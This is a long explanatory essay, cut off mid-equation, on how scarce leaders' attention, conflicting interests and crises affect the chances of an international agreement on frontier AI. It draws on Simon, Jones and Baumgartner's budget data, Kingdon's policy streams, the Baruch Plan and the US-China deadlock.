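# Limited government attention, competing crises, and the chances of international agreement on a new global risk

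## What government attention is and what an international agreement demands of it

Government attention is the time and effort that leaders and senior officials give to a problem. The amount they have available is informally called "bandwidth". A president or foreign minister has a fixed number of working hours, and wars, elections and economic shocks fill most of them, leaving little time for a newly recognised global risk. The main current example of such a risk is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. There are three rival explanations for why governments fail to coordinate on such a risk: their leaders have too little attention to spare, their interests conflict, or no crisis has yet forced them to act.

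The idea of attention as a scarce resource owes much to a 1971 essay by Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reproduces long passages of it. Simon observed that rabbits are plentiful or scarce relative to the lettuce available to them, so a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Information similarly uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the reader. When Simon suggested that his friends include the cost of reading the New York Times in what they spent on it, the total usually alarmed them, though not enough for them to cancel their subscriptions.

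### How problems reach the people who decide

In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) built a theory of American government on Simon's idea. They argue that policymakers seldom lack information, because interest groups, think tanks, agencies and academics supply it unasked, and that the hard part is deciding which problems to leave alone for now.

A government can do thousands of things at once because it divides the labour. The Postal Service delivers the mail whatever the Energy Department is doing, and a unit set up decades ago may still be doing its original task without any senior official having thought about it since. Simon called this parallel processing. Leaders work serially, on one matter after another, because a few people can think seriously about only a few things. Departments handle most questions without them, but decisions that cut across several departments,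 or are controversial enough to need a leader's backing, have to go to the leaders. Creating more departments does not remove the limit, since somebody has to supervise those too. Jones and Baumgartner, using Simon's word, call this limit the "bottleneck" of attention. The equivalent in diplomacy is the executive bottleneck. Some parts of a negotiation need the leader in person, so the leader's time limits how much diplomacy a government can do. Governments usually get round this by delegating, which means leaving a matter to officials who act without the leader's continuous involvement.

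A government's agenda is the short list of problems it is seriously working on at a given time. To get onto it, a problem must reach a certain level of urgency, called the attention threshold. Jones and Baumgartner point out that a warning of the same strength can lead to action when the agenda is nearly empty and to nothing when it is full. The threshold also depends on who is campaigning about the problem and which party holds power. Crowding out occurs when a problem loses attention to another without becoming less serious. In Jones and Baumgartner's example, the public health system may deteriorate while policymakers work on the fairness of the tax system, and it needs a much larger repair by the time they turn to it. Governments also overreact, so the amount of attention a risk receives is a poor guide to its size. Jones and Baumgartner cite the Bush administration's invasion of Iraq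 over supposed weapons of mass destruction as an example of overreaction.

A place on the agenda is the easier part. Jones and Baumgartner observe that it is fairly simple to get a hearing in American government and very hard to get a commitment. What lies between the two is friction, the cost of turning attention into a decision: votes, clearances, vetoes, negotiations. Jones and Baumgartner, in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, put this into a small equation. If decisions cost nothing, a government would respond in proportion to the signals it received:

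R = bS

Here S is the strength of the signal, R is the change in policy, and b, a number below one, is the benefit that the government draws from the information. With a fixed cost of deciding, C, the response becomes

R = bS − C

and the government does nothing until bS exceeds C. Suppose b is 0.5 and C is 10. A signal of 16 then produces no change at all, and a signal of 30 produces a change of 5. The authors themselves think a fixed C unrealistic. Opponents may ignore a small change and mobilise against a large one, and when the signal is strong enough some of them join the bandwagon, so the cost can fall just when the pressure peaks.

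Jones and Baumgartner divide the costs into four kinds. Decision costs are those of reaching agreement, transaction costs are those that come afterwards, such as making sure that everybody complies, and information costs are those of searching. Cognitive costs arise when people do not know that they have a decision to make, which amounts to inattention. This last kind is worth separating from friction, because an extra hour of a president's day reduces inattention but may leave every veto in place. They judge that in advanced democracies decision costs far outweigh transaction costs. This is much less clear between states, because no authority stands above them to enforce a promise, and checking compliance may be as hard as the bargaining.

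The political scientist John Kingdon explained when attention to a problem leads to action by describing three "streams" that run through government more or less independently. In the problem stream, people argue over which conditions count as problems. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often long before anybody wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and the balance of power among politicians. A policy window is a limited period in which a problem has attention, a workable proposal exists and politics allows action. Kingdon called people who join the three streams before the window closes "policy entrepreneurs". A focusing event, meaning a sudden and visible harm that draws attention to a problem, can open a window. Kingdon was describing the federal government of the United States. An international agreement needs overlapping attention, meaning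 a period in which all the governments whose consent matters have the same problem on their agendas. This is harder to achieve than a policy window in one country.

In *Up and down with ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued that domestic problems typically go through an "issue-attention cycle", in which a problem quickly becomes prominent, stays so briefly and then fades, still largely unsolved. The political scientist Matthew Cahn summarises the stages: experts recognise a problem, a crisis brings it to the mass public amid great enthusiasm, support softens as people learn what a solution would cost, interest declines, and the issue then revives only occasionally. Downs was writing about the American public and, as Gupta (2015) notes in a review of later tests of the idea, chiefly about environmental policy. But the cycle also bears on governments, since *In Search of the Issue-Attention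 Cycle* (1985) reports that government organisations are busiest during the peak of public concern or immediately after it. This timing is awkward for a treaty, because enthusiasm drops when the costs become clear, and for a treaty that happens at about the point where negotiators start asking for concessions.

### The stages of an international agreement

To see what an international agreement demands of leaders, suppose several governments are considering one that would let foreign inspectors test each country's frontier AI systems before companies release them.

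**Opening the file.** Someone senior has to decide that the government will work on the proposal, and name a department to lead. This may take only one meeting, but that meeting is hard to get because nobody has yet prepared the matter well enough to make it look urgent. Without it, specialists keep writing papers and officials reply politely to foreign proposals, but the government does not act on them. The choice of lead department also matters more than it may appear. Jones and Baumgartner divide a decision into recognising a problem, characterising it, finding alternatives and choosing, and they argue that the early steps settle much of the outcome. A defence ministry will tend to characterise advanced AI as a weapons problem and a trade ministry as a matter of product standards, so they will consider different solutions.

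**Settling a national position.** The departments now disagree. The foreign ministry wants the agreement, the defence ministry does not want inspectors near military work, the industry ministry worries about trade secrets, and the intelligence services would like to see what other countries have built. Officials can settle much of this among themselves. The rest goes to ministers and finally to the head of government, because one department cannot overrule another. If these leaders have no time, the government ends up with either no position or one that every department can tolerate, which is usually vague.

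**Giving negotiators a mandate.** Ministers, or the leader, must tell the delegation what to seek, what it may concede and where it must stop. Someone with authority has to read the draft and anticipate how the negotiations may develop. A delegation without a mandate can attend, listen and explain, but it cannot commit its government to anything. A very narrow mandate causes a milder form of the same problem. It saves ministers time at the start, but the negotiators must then return for fresh instructions whenever the other side suggests something new.

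**Making concessions.** Officials do most of the negotiating, sometimes for years, and may need no leader at all on technical points such as how long a test lasts or who may see the results. They get stuck on trades between subjects. If one government will admit inspectors only in return for looser export controls on computer chips, the other needs someone with authority over both inspections and chips to accept. A concession that disappoints a powerful domestic industry also tends to need approval from the person who will be blamed for it. Leaders on both sides have to be available at the same time, too. An offer that one leader makes in March is of little use if the other cannot look at it until after an autumn election, when the first may be dealing with a war. The talks can continue in the meantime, with the disputed passages still in square brackets.

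**Ratifying.** Many agreements need the consent of a legislature. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, which creates friction and means the leader must spend time persuading individual senators. The legislature has a bottleneck too. Jones and Baumgartner remark that committees in Congress can examine many subjects in parallel, but the full chamber must debate the controversial ones, and even routine votes take time. If nobody finds that time, the country has signed the agreement but is not bound by it. Governments can avoid the vote by choosing a non-binding declaration or, where their constitution permits it, an agreement on the executive's authority alone. Either choice lowers the friction but usually makes the commitment easier for the next government to drop.

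To carry out an agreement, states hire inspectors, change their laws and pay for the work every year. Most of this suits government departments well, because they can continue it for decades without leaders' attention. Leaders have to turn their attention back to the agreement when a country breaks the rules or the money runs out. If they do not, breaches go unanswered and the inspectorate shrinks.

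An international agreement may require little of a leader's time in total, but leaders in more than one country have to give that time at particular moments. A president who spends a week on AI in the wrong month may contribute less than one who is available for an hour when the negotiators are stuck.

### Attention, staff capacity and political will

People who say that a government "lacks the bandwidth" for a problem may mean any of three things. They may mean that it lacks attention in the sense used so far, the time of leaders and senior officials. They may mean that it lacks staff capacity, meaning enough people with the skills to draft a text, test a system or notice a bad clause. Or they may be saying politely that it lacks political will, the readiness to accept the downsides of acting.

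Each can be missing while the others are present. A science ministry may employ AI specialists who have not had an hour with the prime minister in a year. A leader may care a great deal about the inspection agreement but have nobody who can say how an inspector would check that the system a company hands over is the one it intends to sell. A government with every expert it needs may also study the proposal closely and still refuse. Jones and Baumgartner hold that "choice presupposes attention," so a government cannot change its course on an issue it does not attend to, though it may attend to the issue and still decide to leave things as they are.

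The remedies differ accordingly. More money adds staff capacity fairly directly, but it does not reliably add attention and can use it up. Simon's rule, in another passage that Conversable Economist reproduces, was that a new unit relieves the rest of an organisation only if it absorbs more information than it produces. By that rule, a new AI office helps if it settles disputes before they reach the minister, but not if it sends the minister a forty-page briefing every week. *Attention and Organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien's survey of research on attention in firms, lists control systems, communication and incentives among the things that steer attention, so an organisation can influence where its attention goes even if the supply is fixed. Neither more staff nor better-directed attention makes a government willing to accept burdens that it has understood and rejected.

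Attention and will are hard to tell apart from outside. Leaders find time for what they want to do, and "we have not had time to consider it" is a convenient way to refuse without giving a reason. If a government has spent almost no senior time on an AI agreement, that alone does not show whether other crises took up the time or the leader had already decided that the agreement was not worth having. Attention can also affect will, since close study of a risk sometimes changes how much a government is willing to give up to reduce it.

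The three explanations imply different outcomes if the leaders of the main AI powers each had several more free hours a week, with the same interests as before and no disaster to alarm them. If scarce attention is the main obstacle, some agreements that now stall would go through. If conflicting interests are the main obstacle, the extra hours would mostly lead to better-prepared refusals. If governments move only after a crisis, the leaders would spend the hours on something else, or talk about AI but put off the difficult commitments.

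## The case that scarce attention is the main obstacle

People who blame scarce attention expect that governments would reach agreements if officials had more time to work on them. They argue that a risk that has not yet hurt anybody seldom looks urgent beside a war or a recession. Governments may therefore put off dealing with it, even if all of them would gain from an agreement and no legislature would block one.

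If scarce attention is the main obstacle, we would expect governments to do too little about a problem for years and then a great deal at once. Political scientists have looked for that pattern in several decades of government records.

### The model of disproportionate response

Jones and Baumgartner offered their model as a replacement for incrementalism, the theory that governments make policy by adjusting last year's policy a little. In its simplest form:

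policy this year = policy last year + a random adjustment

If spending moved like this, a chart of yearly changes would form a bell curve (a normal distribution). Most changes would be close to the average, a fair number would be moderate, and almost none would be very large.

A perfectly attentive government would also produce a bell curve. Its officials would watch many indicators, weight each by its importance, add them up and adjust policy to the total. Some indicators would jump sharply because of events such as wars and financial crises. But under the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, whatever the distribution of each quantity. Jones and Baumgartner checked this by generating 10,000 random values for each of five indicators whose distributions were far from bell-shaped, and found that the sum was very close to a bell curve.

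In practice, they argue, officials focus on one or two indicators and neglect the rest until something forces them to look. American policymakers had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq but treated it as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse appeared.

Neglected problems do not go away, so the next part of the model covers the backlog. A hypothetical government responds fully to pressure of 10 units or more, but deals with only a fifth of any weaker pressure. A problem adds 4 units of pressure every year, and any pressure the government doesn't deal with carries over to the next year.

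| Year | New pressure | Carried over | Total | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.8 | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 |

The response in year four is six times that of year three, although the problem has grown at the same rate throughout. Newspaper readers that year would look for an event that caused the change, but there was none. A backlog can also shrink because some problems go away on their own, which Jones and Baumgartner's version allows for.

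To imitate the bandwagon effect, by which a strong signal can bring on more action than the problem calls for, Jones and Baumgartner drop the fixed cost of deciding and cube the signal instead:

R = bS³

With b set at 1, a signal of 0.5 produces a response of 0.125, while a signal four times as strong produces a response of 8, which is 64 times as large. They admit that the cube is arbitrary, but they needed a curve that stays almost flat for weak signals and then rises sharply.

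### What the budgets show

The usual measure of this pattern is kurtosis. A set of changes has high kurtosis when it contains more tiny and huge changes than a bell curve would, and fewer in between. A bell curve scores 3. The five indicators scored 2.94 when Jones and Baumgartner weighted them equally, and 5.65 when they gave one indicator 80 per cent of the weight and the other four 5 per cent each. Many researchers prefer a variant called L-kurtosis, which is less sensitive to a few extreme values. On that scale, a bell curve scores about 0.123 and the maximum is 1.

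Jones and Baumgartner collected the yearly percentage changes in each category of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003, after inflation. A chart of these changes has a tall, thin peak of very small changes and long tails of very large ones. In *Explaining Punctuations*, Baumgartner and Epp (2013) extended the series to 2009 and found an L-kurtosis of 0.571 across 3,581 yearly changes. Other researchers have found the same shape in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and the spending of Texas school districts.

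The pattern is hardly in doubt, but it has more than one cause. The argument from the central limit theorem assumes that governments face many problems whose ups and downs roughly cancel out, but a single programme may depend on one thing that changes suddenly. Baumgartner and Epp found that 26 of the 360 most extreme changes were in disaster relief and none were in Social Security, the state pension. Hurricane damage varies far more from year to year than the number of old people does. Tax receipts also jump in all 50 American states. Baumgartner and Epp conclude that a government with no limits on its attention and no friction would still make some sudden changes, so the figure of 0.571 overstates how much neglect there is.

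They also tested whether jumps simply reflect new leaders who want different things. If so, a new president's first budget should contain more jumps than later ones. But extreme changes made up 10.12 per cent of first budgets and 10.04 per cent of later ones. This mildly supports the attention view, although the same numbers would appear if new presidents wanted large changes and Congress stopped them.

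The direct test of attention is much weaker. Baumgartner and Epp compared spending on subjects that were often on the front page of the New York Times with spending on other subjects, this time counting the most extreme fifth of changes as jumps. Their percentages work out at 6 jumps in 26 cases for the prominent subjects and 16 in 84 for the others. One jump fewer in the first group would have made the two rates almost equal. The link with public opinion is stronger. After a sharp shift in the public's policy mood, 34 per cent of spending changes were jumps, against 17 per cent at other times. But the effect would be the same whether the public had changed its mind about what it wants or had just noticed a problem.

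Observing officials as they decide what to ignore would help most. Baumgartner and Epp wrote in 2013 that remarkably few researchers had done this, and called it perhaps the biggest gap in the field.

### Friction along the way to a decision

In 2009 Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, took the same approach to the United States, Denmark and Belgium. They assembled 32 series of records, from election results and news coverage through parliamentary questions and laws to budgets. Early in the process one person can often act alone, as when a member of parliament asks a question. Later on many people have to agree. They therefore expected kurtosis to rise from one stage to the next, and these are some of their L-kurtosis scores:

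| | United States | Denmark | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 0.25 (presidency) | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Legislation | 0.25 (laws passed) | 0.26 (bills and government reports) | 0.29 (laws passed) |
| Budgets | 0.48 (budget authority) | 0.43 (outlays) | 0.64 |

None of the 32 series follows a bell curve, and budgets stand out in all three countries. The earlier stages fit the theory less well. American laws score no higher than presidential elections, and New York Times stories score 0.28, slightly more than either. The Belgian figures also cover only about ten years of changes. So the claim that friction grows along the process is well supported for budgets but only weakly supported for the earlier stages.

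Baumgartner and colleagues compare this to earthquakes. Friction holds two plates of the earth's crust in place while pressure builds between them, and when they slip, the pressure is released all at once. The earthquake can be violent without any new force to set it off. Governments that have neglected a risk for ten years may likewise try to do ten years' work in a few months, which is a poor way to write a treaty on a subject as technical as testing AI systems.

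In *The calm before the storm*, Joly and Richter (2022) found the same mixture of small changes and large jumps in foreign policy as in domestic budgets. They examined troop deployments, foreign aid and trade, mostly between 1995 and 2015, and found the pattern in all three, more extreme where they judged friction to be greater. They note that a handful of people at the top of the executive make most foreign policy, with little interest from the press or parliament. Someone who fails to interest the minister in a new idea about schools can try a committee, a city or a newspaper, but someone with a new idea about a treaty has fewer alternatives. Between states, the resistance inside each government combines with the resistance of governments to one another, which Joly and Richter call "international friction".

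Some evidence also comes from the European Council, where the European Union's heads of government meet. Carammia (2012), in *Policy punctuations and issue diversity on the European Council agenda*, reports that the Council's agenda grew more varied over time but repeatedly narrowed to fewer subjects. The study attributes this to leaders' limited capacity and their need to respond to incoming news, which is the mechanism the attention view relies on. Still, neither of these studies measures how many agreements leaders would have reached with more time. Joly and Richter also attribute some of the stability to powerful states defending arrangements that suit them, which is a matter of interests rather than attention.

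### How a risk falls off a full agenda

Suppose a prime minister can attend to five problems at a time, and her staff score each problem's urgency out of 100. Inflation scores 80, a hospital strike 70, a budget vote 65, a fishing dispute 55 and the danger from frontier AI 45. A shortage of prison cells comes sixth with 40, and she leaves it to the justice minister. AI is just urgent enough to be on her agenda, so she reads a paper on it every fortnight and has asked the foreign minister to explore an agreement with two other governments.

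War then breaks out in a neighbouring country and enters the list at 95. The fishing dispute drops to fifth place and AI to sixth. The AI systems are as dangerous as they were the week before, and the prime minister's view of them has not changed. But AI needed a score above 40 to hold fifth place before the war, and now it needs one above 55. The fortnightly papers go unread. The foreign minister may go on exploring, but when the other governments ask what she is prepared to concede, nobody can get her an answer.

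Baumgartner and colleagues likewise expect the attention threshold to rise during a war or an economic crisis. One crisis can also take up several places on the agenda. If the war in the example drives up fuel prices and sends refugees across the border, the prime minister may have to drop the fishing dispute and the budget vote as well.

If AI had been second on the list, the war would have moved it to third and the talks would have continued. Crowding out is therefore a danger mainly for problems near the bottom of the agenda. A crisis can also help some problems get attention. Baumgartner and colleagues note that attention to one subject can lower the threshold for related ones, as happened in the United States with anything that touched on the "war on terror". Advocates of an AI agreement might get a hearing in wartime by talking about autonomous weapons, though a government trying to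 win a war may decide that it wants the weapons more than the agreement.

### Why a new global risk ranks low

The example assumed that AI came fifth. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggested why it might when he sketched a senior policymaker's day in *Import AI 410*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research. The policymaker thinks about a land war in Europe while making coffee, about trade and rising prices over breakfast, and about a possible collision between the United States and China in the car. Next comes a classified briefing about seventeen groups planning attacks on the public. Then an earnest young person with a PhD explains that something like a god will arrive in two years, and that everyone will die unless the government makes it a priority now.

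Much of the policymaker's existing work has a deadline. A budget has to pass before the money runs out, and a summit happens whether or not the leader has prepared for it. Clark's visitor also gives a date, but other experts dispute it, and nothing happens to a government that ignores it this month. A leader can reasonably put the subject off week after week.

Nobody in government is responsible for the subject, either. In Clark's example, the policymaker looks for staff to learn about AI and finds that they are all overworked. The things they might drop include medical issues that constituents care about and economic policy that affects jobs, so the policymaker drops nothing and adds AI to the existing workload. An established problem has a department that keeps raising it with the leader. According to Baumgartner and colleagues, a government may not track a new problem systematically while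 it is below the threshold, and may create an agency for it only afterwards. A new risk is therefore likely to lack an advocate inside the government in its early years, when an advocate would help most.

The experts disagree about whether there is a problem. In Clark's sketch, some consider current AI hype, some think it is very important and that governments should leave it alone, and others think it may well kill everyone. This is worse than ordinary disagreement among advisers, who may differ on how to end a hospital strike but agree that it is happening. Working out which AI experts are right takes time, and a busy person who cannot tell has a decent excuse for waiting.

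A strike also has patients whom the evening news can film, while a new risk may have no visible victims. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that most people once saw AI as a fairly mundane technology, like the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency, and that it was hard to persuade policymakers to do more than leave it alone. He adds that uncertainty about what form AI's effects would take made good policy difficult to design, even for those willing to act. The lack of visible victims is a reason for low attention, but it equally supports the view that governments need a crisis before they act.

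Success brings policymakers little credit either, and they would get more by spending the same week ending a strike. Clark observes that if a policymaker does everything right, a catastrophe does not happen, or happens later. Most people never knew about the danger, and most of those who did never believed in it. When the policymaker goes back to the worried expert for some appreciation, the expert says that these were the minimum steps and that the hard problems are still to come.

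Clark and Amodei both help to run a company with a large stake in AI policy. They describe officials from the outside, and Clark's policymaker is imaginary. The sketch is persuasive about why a sensible person might not get round to AI, but a good part of it concerns obstacles other than lack of time. Export controls on computers anger a very large industry and add to international tension. A new government institute takes people or money from somebody else's priority. Voluntary commitments require negotiating with companies that have more staff on the matter and better information, and afterwards critics say that the companies have captured the policymaker. Legislation uses up political favours and leaves its sponsor open to attack for years. More time would help the policymaker understand AI, but it would not make the chip industry less angry about export controls.

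### Whether the jumps come from vetoes

A sceptic could accept every figure so far and still say that attention does little to explain them. Legislatures, coalition partners and budget rules also block policy change until the pressure for it becomes too strong. One of Jones and Baumgartner's own simulations supports this objection. It uses the kind of threshold and backlog described earlier, but the simulated government reads every signal correctly and only its procedures hold it back. Over a million periods, it also produces many small changes and some very large ones. Budget jumps alone therefore cannot show that leaders were not paying attention.

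Jones and Baumgartner reply that the simulated chart is less extreme than the real one, so institutional friction "cannot fully account for budget distributions".

That reply is weak because it relies on how two charts look. The reported kurtosis of the simulated series is 371, far above the 66 that Baumgartner and colleagues later reported for American budget authority. A few extreme values can change kurtosis a lot, so these figures neither refute nor support the reply.

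News coverage is better evidence, because editors can change the subject overnight without asking a legislature, yet coverage still jumps in all three countries that Baumgartner and colleagues studied. They infer that friction explains only part of the pattern. A comparison of constitutions supports the same conclusion. The American system offers many more opportunities to block a decision than Denmark's, which has a single-chamber parliament, so if vetoes caused most of the jumps, American budgets should be far more erratic than Danish ones. They score only slightly higher, at 0.48 against 0.43, and Belgium's score is higher than both. The comparison is imperfect, because a federal system with many vetoes also gives reformers more places to start.

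Evidence from the pandemic poses problems for both sides. *Evaluating Punctuated Equilibrium Dynamics within a Crisis Context* (Policy & Politics, 2023) reports similar cycles of stability and sudden change in democracies and autocracies, over months or even weeks. Because autocrats generally face fewer formal vetoes, this similarity counts against the sceptic. But COVID-19 was near the top of almost every government's agenda, so policy can evidently change in sudden jumps when leaders are paying close attention.

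The sceptic's argument is strongest for the later stages of policymaking. Elections and budgets in one country respond to the same events, so Baumgartner and colleagues attribute the difference between them to institutions. Scarce attention better explains why a proposal never gets started than why it fails once many people have to approve it.

Defenders of the attention view reply that leaders overcome many vetoes by spending time on them, so some of what looks like friction is a shortage of leaders' time. But persuasion works much less well on people who have studied the proposal and oppose it than on those who are undecided or open to a trade.

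## The case that conflicting interests are the main obstacle

People who blame conflicting interests think that a government's claim to be too busy is usually an excuse. If the leaders of the main AI powers wanted an agreement on frontier AI, they would make time for it by putting off something less important to them.

These leaders have also found time for AI itself. In 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan meant to shield the industry from strict regulation, and in December the president signed an executive order against state AI laws. The British government had promised to regulate AI, but concentrated on attracting American investment and negotiated a "Technology Prosperity Deal" with the United States. Lack of time does not easily explain why the same governments did so little together to limit AI's dangers.

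### Chatham House's account of the deadlock

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) give these examples in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a detailed statement of the interests view written for the London policy institute Chatham House. They argue that governments have had enough foresight about AI, but that a "fundamental misalignment among the main players" stops them from agreeing, and that better-designed summits will not fix this.

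Most of the deadlock is between the United States and China, as the agreement on foreign inspectors shows. Wilkinson and colleagues see no reason for the United States to accept limits by treaty, because it is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at any time. They say China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its training processes or to model weights, the numbers a system learns in training, which a thief could copy. Both governments also believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that matches people at most mental work, would gain an advantage no rival could equal. They therefore fear that inspectors may be spies and that any delay may let a rival build it first.

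Other governments have their own reasons to hold back. The European Union worries about growth and an American backlash. Many developing countries depend on the United States or China for the technology and would rather secure access to it than write strict rules. The United Nations cannot overrule its members and works by consensus, so its texts tend to contain only what the most reluctant government will accept.

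Companies also have a lot of money at stake. When Wilkinson and colleagues wrote, industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion, whereas the EU had set aside €1 billion to enforce and implement its AI Act. Firms lose when they have to reveal how their systems work or wait for someone to test them, and they can afford to lobby against both requirements.

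The argument about the United States is weaker than it looks. Washington can regulate American companies without a treaty, but it cannot regulate Chinese ones, and a Chinese system that escaped its makers' control could also harm Americans. Governments commonly sign treaties for this reason. China's refusal of inspections is a stronger obstacle, although it rules out only one way of checking compliance. Officials might find another that both sides could accept, but they would have to spend time looking. Some of the other barriers, such as a regulator's shortage of computers or specialists, are not conflicts of interest. Disagreement about the facts is not necessarily one either, because the two governments may still want the same thing.

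Wilkinson and colleagues also concede a point that supports the attention view. They write that AI was still "a peripheral concern to decision-makers" in March 2026, and that the diplomats who would have to negotiate an agreement were largely unaware of AI's implications. This is hard to reconcile with a contest for world supremacy. Perhaps leaders thought of AI as an industry and a source of power, and gave very little thought to its shared dangers. If so, attention to the dangers was still scarce, and nobody could yet know what leaders would have wanted after studying them.

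They did, however, predict that attention to AI would change within 24 months, and they saw no prospect of the deadlock changing in that time without a crisis. If leaders are preoccupied with AI's dangers by early 2028 but still reach no substantive agreement, the interests view will look much stronger. The talks on AI that the United States and China announced in September 2026 are an early test of this.

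### The Baruch Plan

Atomic weapons are an older test, because by 1946 they clearly had the attention of both Washington and Moscow. American bombs had destroyed two Japanese cities in August 1945, and Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb.

In December 1945 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, raised international control of atomic energy at a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* records that the Soviet side put the subject last on a long agenda. Given the Soviet bomb programme, Moscow was probably pretending not to care, so the order of the agenda is a poor measure of its attention. Stalin then agreed in principle to some form of UN control, although *This Day In History* describes Byrnes's plan as hazy and rather hastily put together.

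Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his undersecretary, to work out a proper policy. Acheson saw that the committee needed help from people "with the necessary time and skills", in the words of an introduction to the Department of State's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). He brought in a group of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and was led by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. In a covering letter of 17 March, Acheson (1946) dates his committee's appointment to 7 January, so the work took about ten weeks. Delegation had quickly solved the problem of senior officials' shortage of time.

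HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced* quotes the consultants' conclusion that nobody would be safe under a treaty that outlawed atomic weapons and relied only on inspectors to catch cheats. The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would be the sole owner of the technology and promote its peaceful use. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, their scheme relied on openness and cooperation, rather than immediate punishment, to keep states in line.

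President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams's 2005 retrospective for the Carnegie Endowment). He kept the plan's international authority but added a demand that any country that broke the rules be certain to face punishment, and he insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto that punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

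The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, all of which were American, and arrange the controls afterwards.

Either sequence would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its own programme while the United States still had the only bombs. If the arrangement then collapsed, the Americans would have kept their weapons and learned where the Soviet facilities were. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The veto mattered to the Soviet Union because it was usually outnumbered at the UN and had little other protection there.

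*You need to know about the Baruch plan*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the negotiations up to 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957.

This is good evidence that close attention is not enough. A disaster was not enough either, since Hiroshima had already shown what the weapon could do. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that there may be no such demonstration of future technologies before governments try to control them. In that respect, negotiators had an easier task in 1946 than they have with AI.

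The failure of the Baruch Plan is weaker evidence that American and Soviet interests could never have met. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that radical schemes for control can win broad support, though some of it may be insincere. Baruch made the terms harsher late in the process, and nobody knows how Stalin would have answered the milder version. The United States also had a monopoly on atomic bombs in 1946, whereas in AI it has a lead over a strong competitor. And an atomic bomb mainly endangers its owner's enemies, while an AI system that nobody can control endangers its owner too.

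### How attention can make agreement harder

Some people go further and argue that attention can make things worse. A president who is persuaded that frontier AI is dangerous will probably also be persuaded that it is powerful. She may then want an agreement, or she may want her own country to develop it first. Once two leaders have promised their voters victory in a race, each loses face by making a concession, which was not a problem when only specialists cared about the subject.

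Attention can also make a shared risk a partisan issue. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied early AI laws in American states. In December 2021 they sent a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 replied. Of these, 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed about methods. Among Democrats, 67 per cent favoured formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. On autonomous weapons, 65 per cent of Democrats thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans.

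The same thing happened in state legislatures. In 2019 Illinois required employers to tell job applicants if AI would analyse their video interviews, and to get their consent. Both parties supported the bill, which went through committee without debate. Two years later, legislators considered making some of these employers report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. The proposal had no means of enforcement, but a small group of Republicans voted against it, which the paper interprets as the beginning of a party divide. In Colorado, a 2021 bill about discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote.

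Jacobson and colleagues suggest that the early agreement may have been a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may have accepted mild rules to head off stricter ones, and Democrats because they hoped to add stricter ones later. The parties could agree on AI while the issue was new and vague, but began to disagree when somebody made a specific proposal. A treaty has to be specific, and the two-thirds rule in the US Senate normally lets one determined party block it.

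But the study does not measure attention. It examines what legislators were arguing about and infers that the room for cooperation narrows as an issue matures. Its response rate was about 2 per cent. All four of the laws it examines had passed, so it leaves out any bills that party conflict killed. Its cases concern hiring, insurance, bail and facial recognition, and a danger that threatens everybody might divide people differently.

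More recent evidence is mixed. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which tracks American opinion daily, found Republicans more favourable than Democrats to AI development from December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and Congress. The paper suggests that people may like a powerful technology better when their own party is in charge. In May 2026, the New York Times described growing unease about AI as common ground between the parties, in a report quoted in Political Wire's *One Issue Uniting Democrats and Republicans* (2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter reports that Democrats are arguing over whether to challenge the technology industry or court it. So public attention has grown without yet producing two clear party positions. However, the shared unease is vague, and vagueness is what allowed agreement in the state legislatures.

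### Whether attention can change what governments want

Governments often don't know what they want before they have looked closely at a problem, although the interests view assumes they do. A defence ministry may oppose inspectors until its own engineers report that they cannot reliably control the system the ministry is trying to protect. The ministry still wants the country to be secure, but it has changed its mind about what security requires.

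Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to argue that such a change could lead selfish governments to accept a moratorium, an agreed halt, on superintelligence. By superintelligence they mean AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant work. In their model, two countries each choose to race or to pause, and each country's expected payoff is

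chance of winning × [s − (1 − s)C] + chance of losing × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

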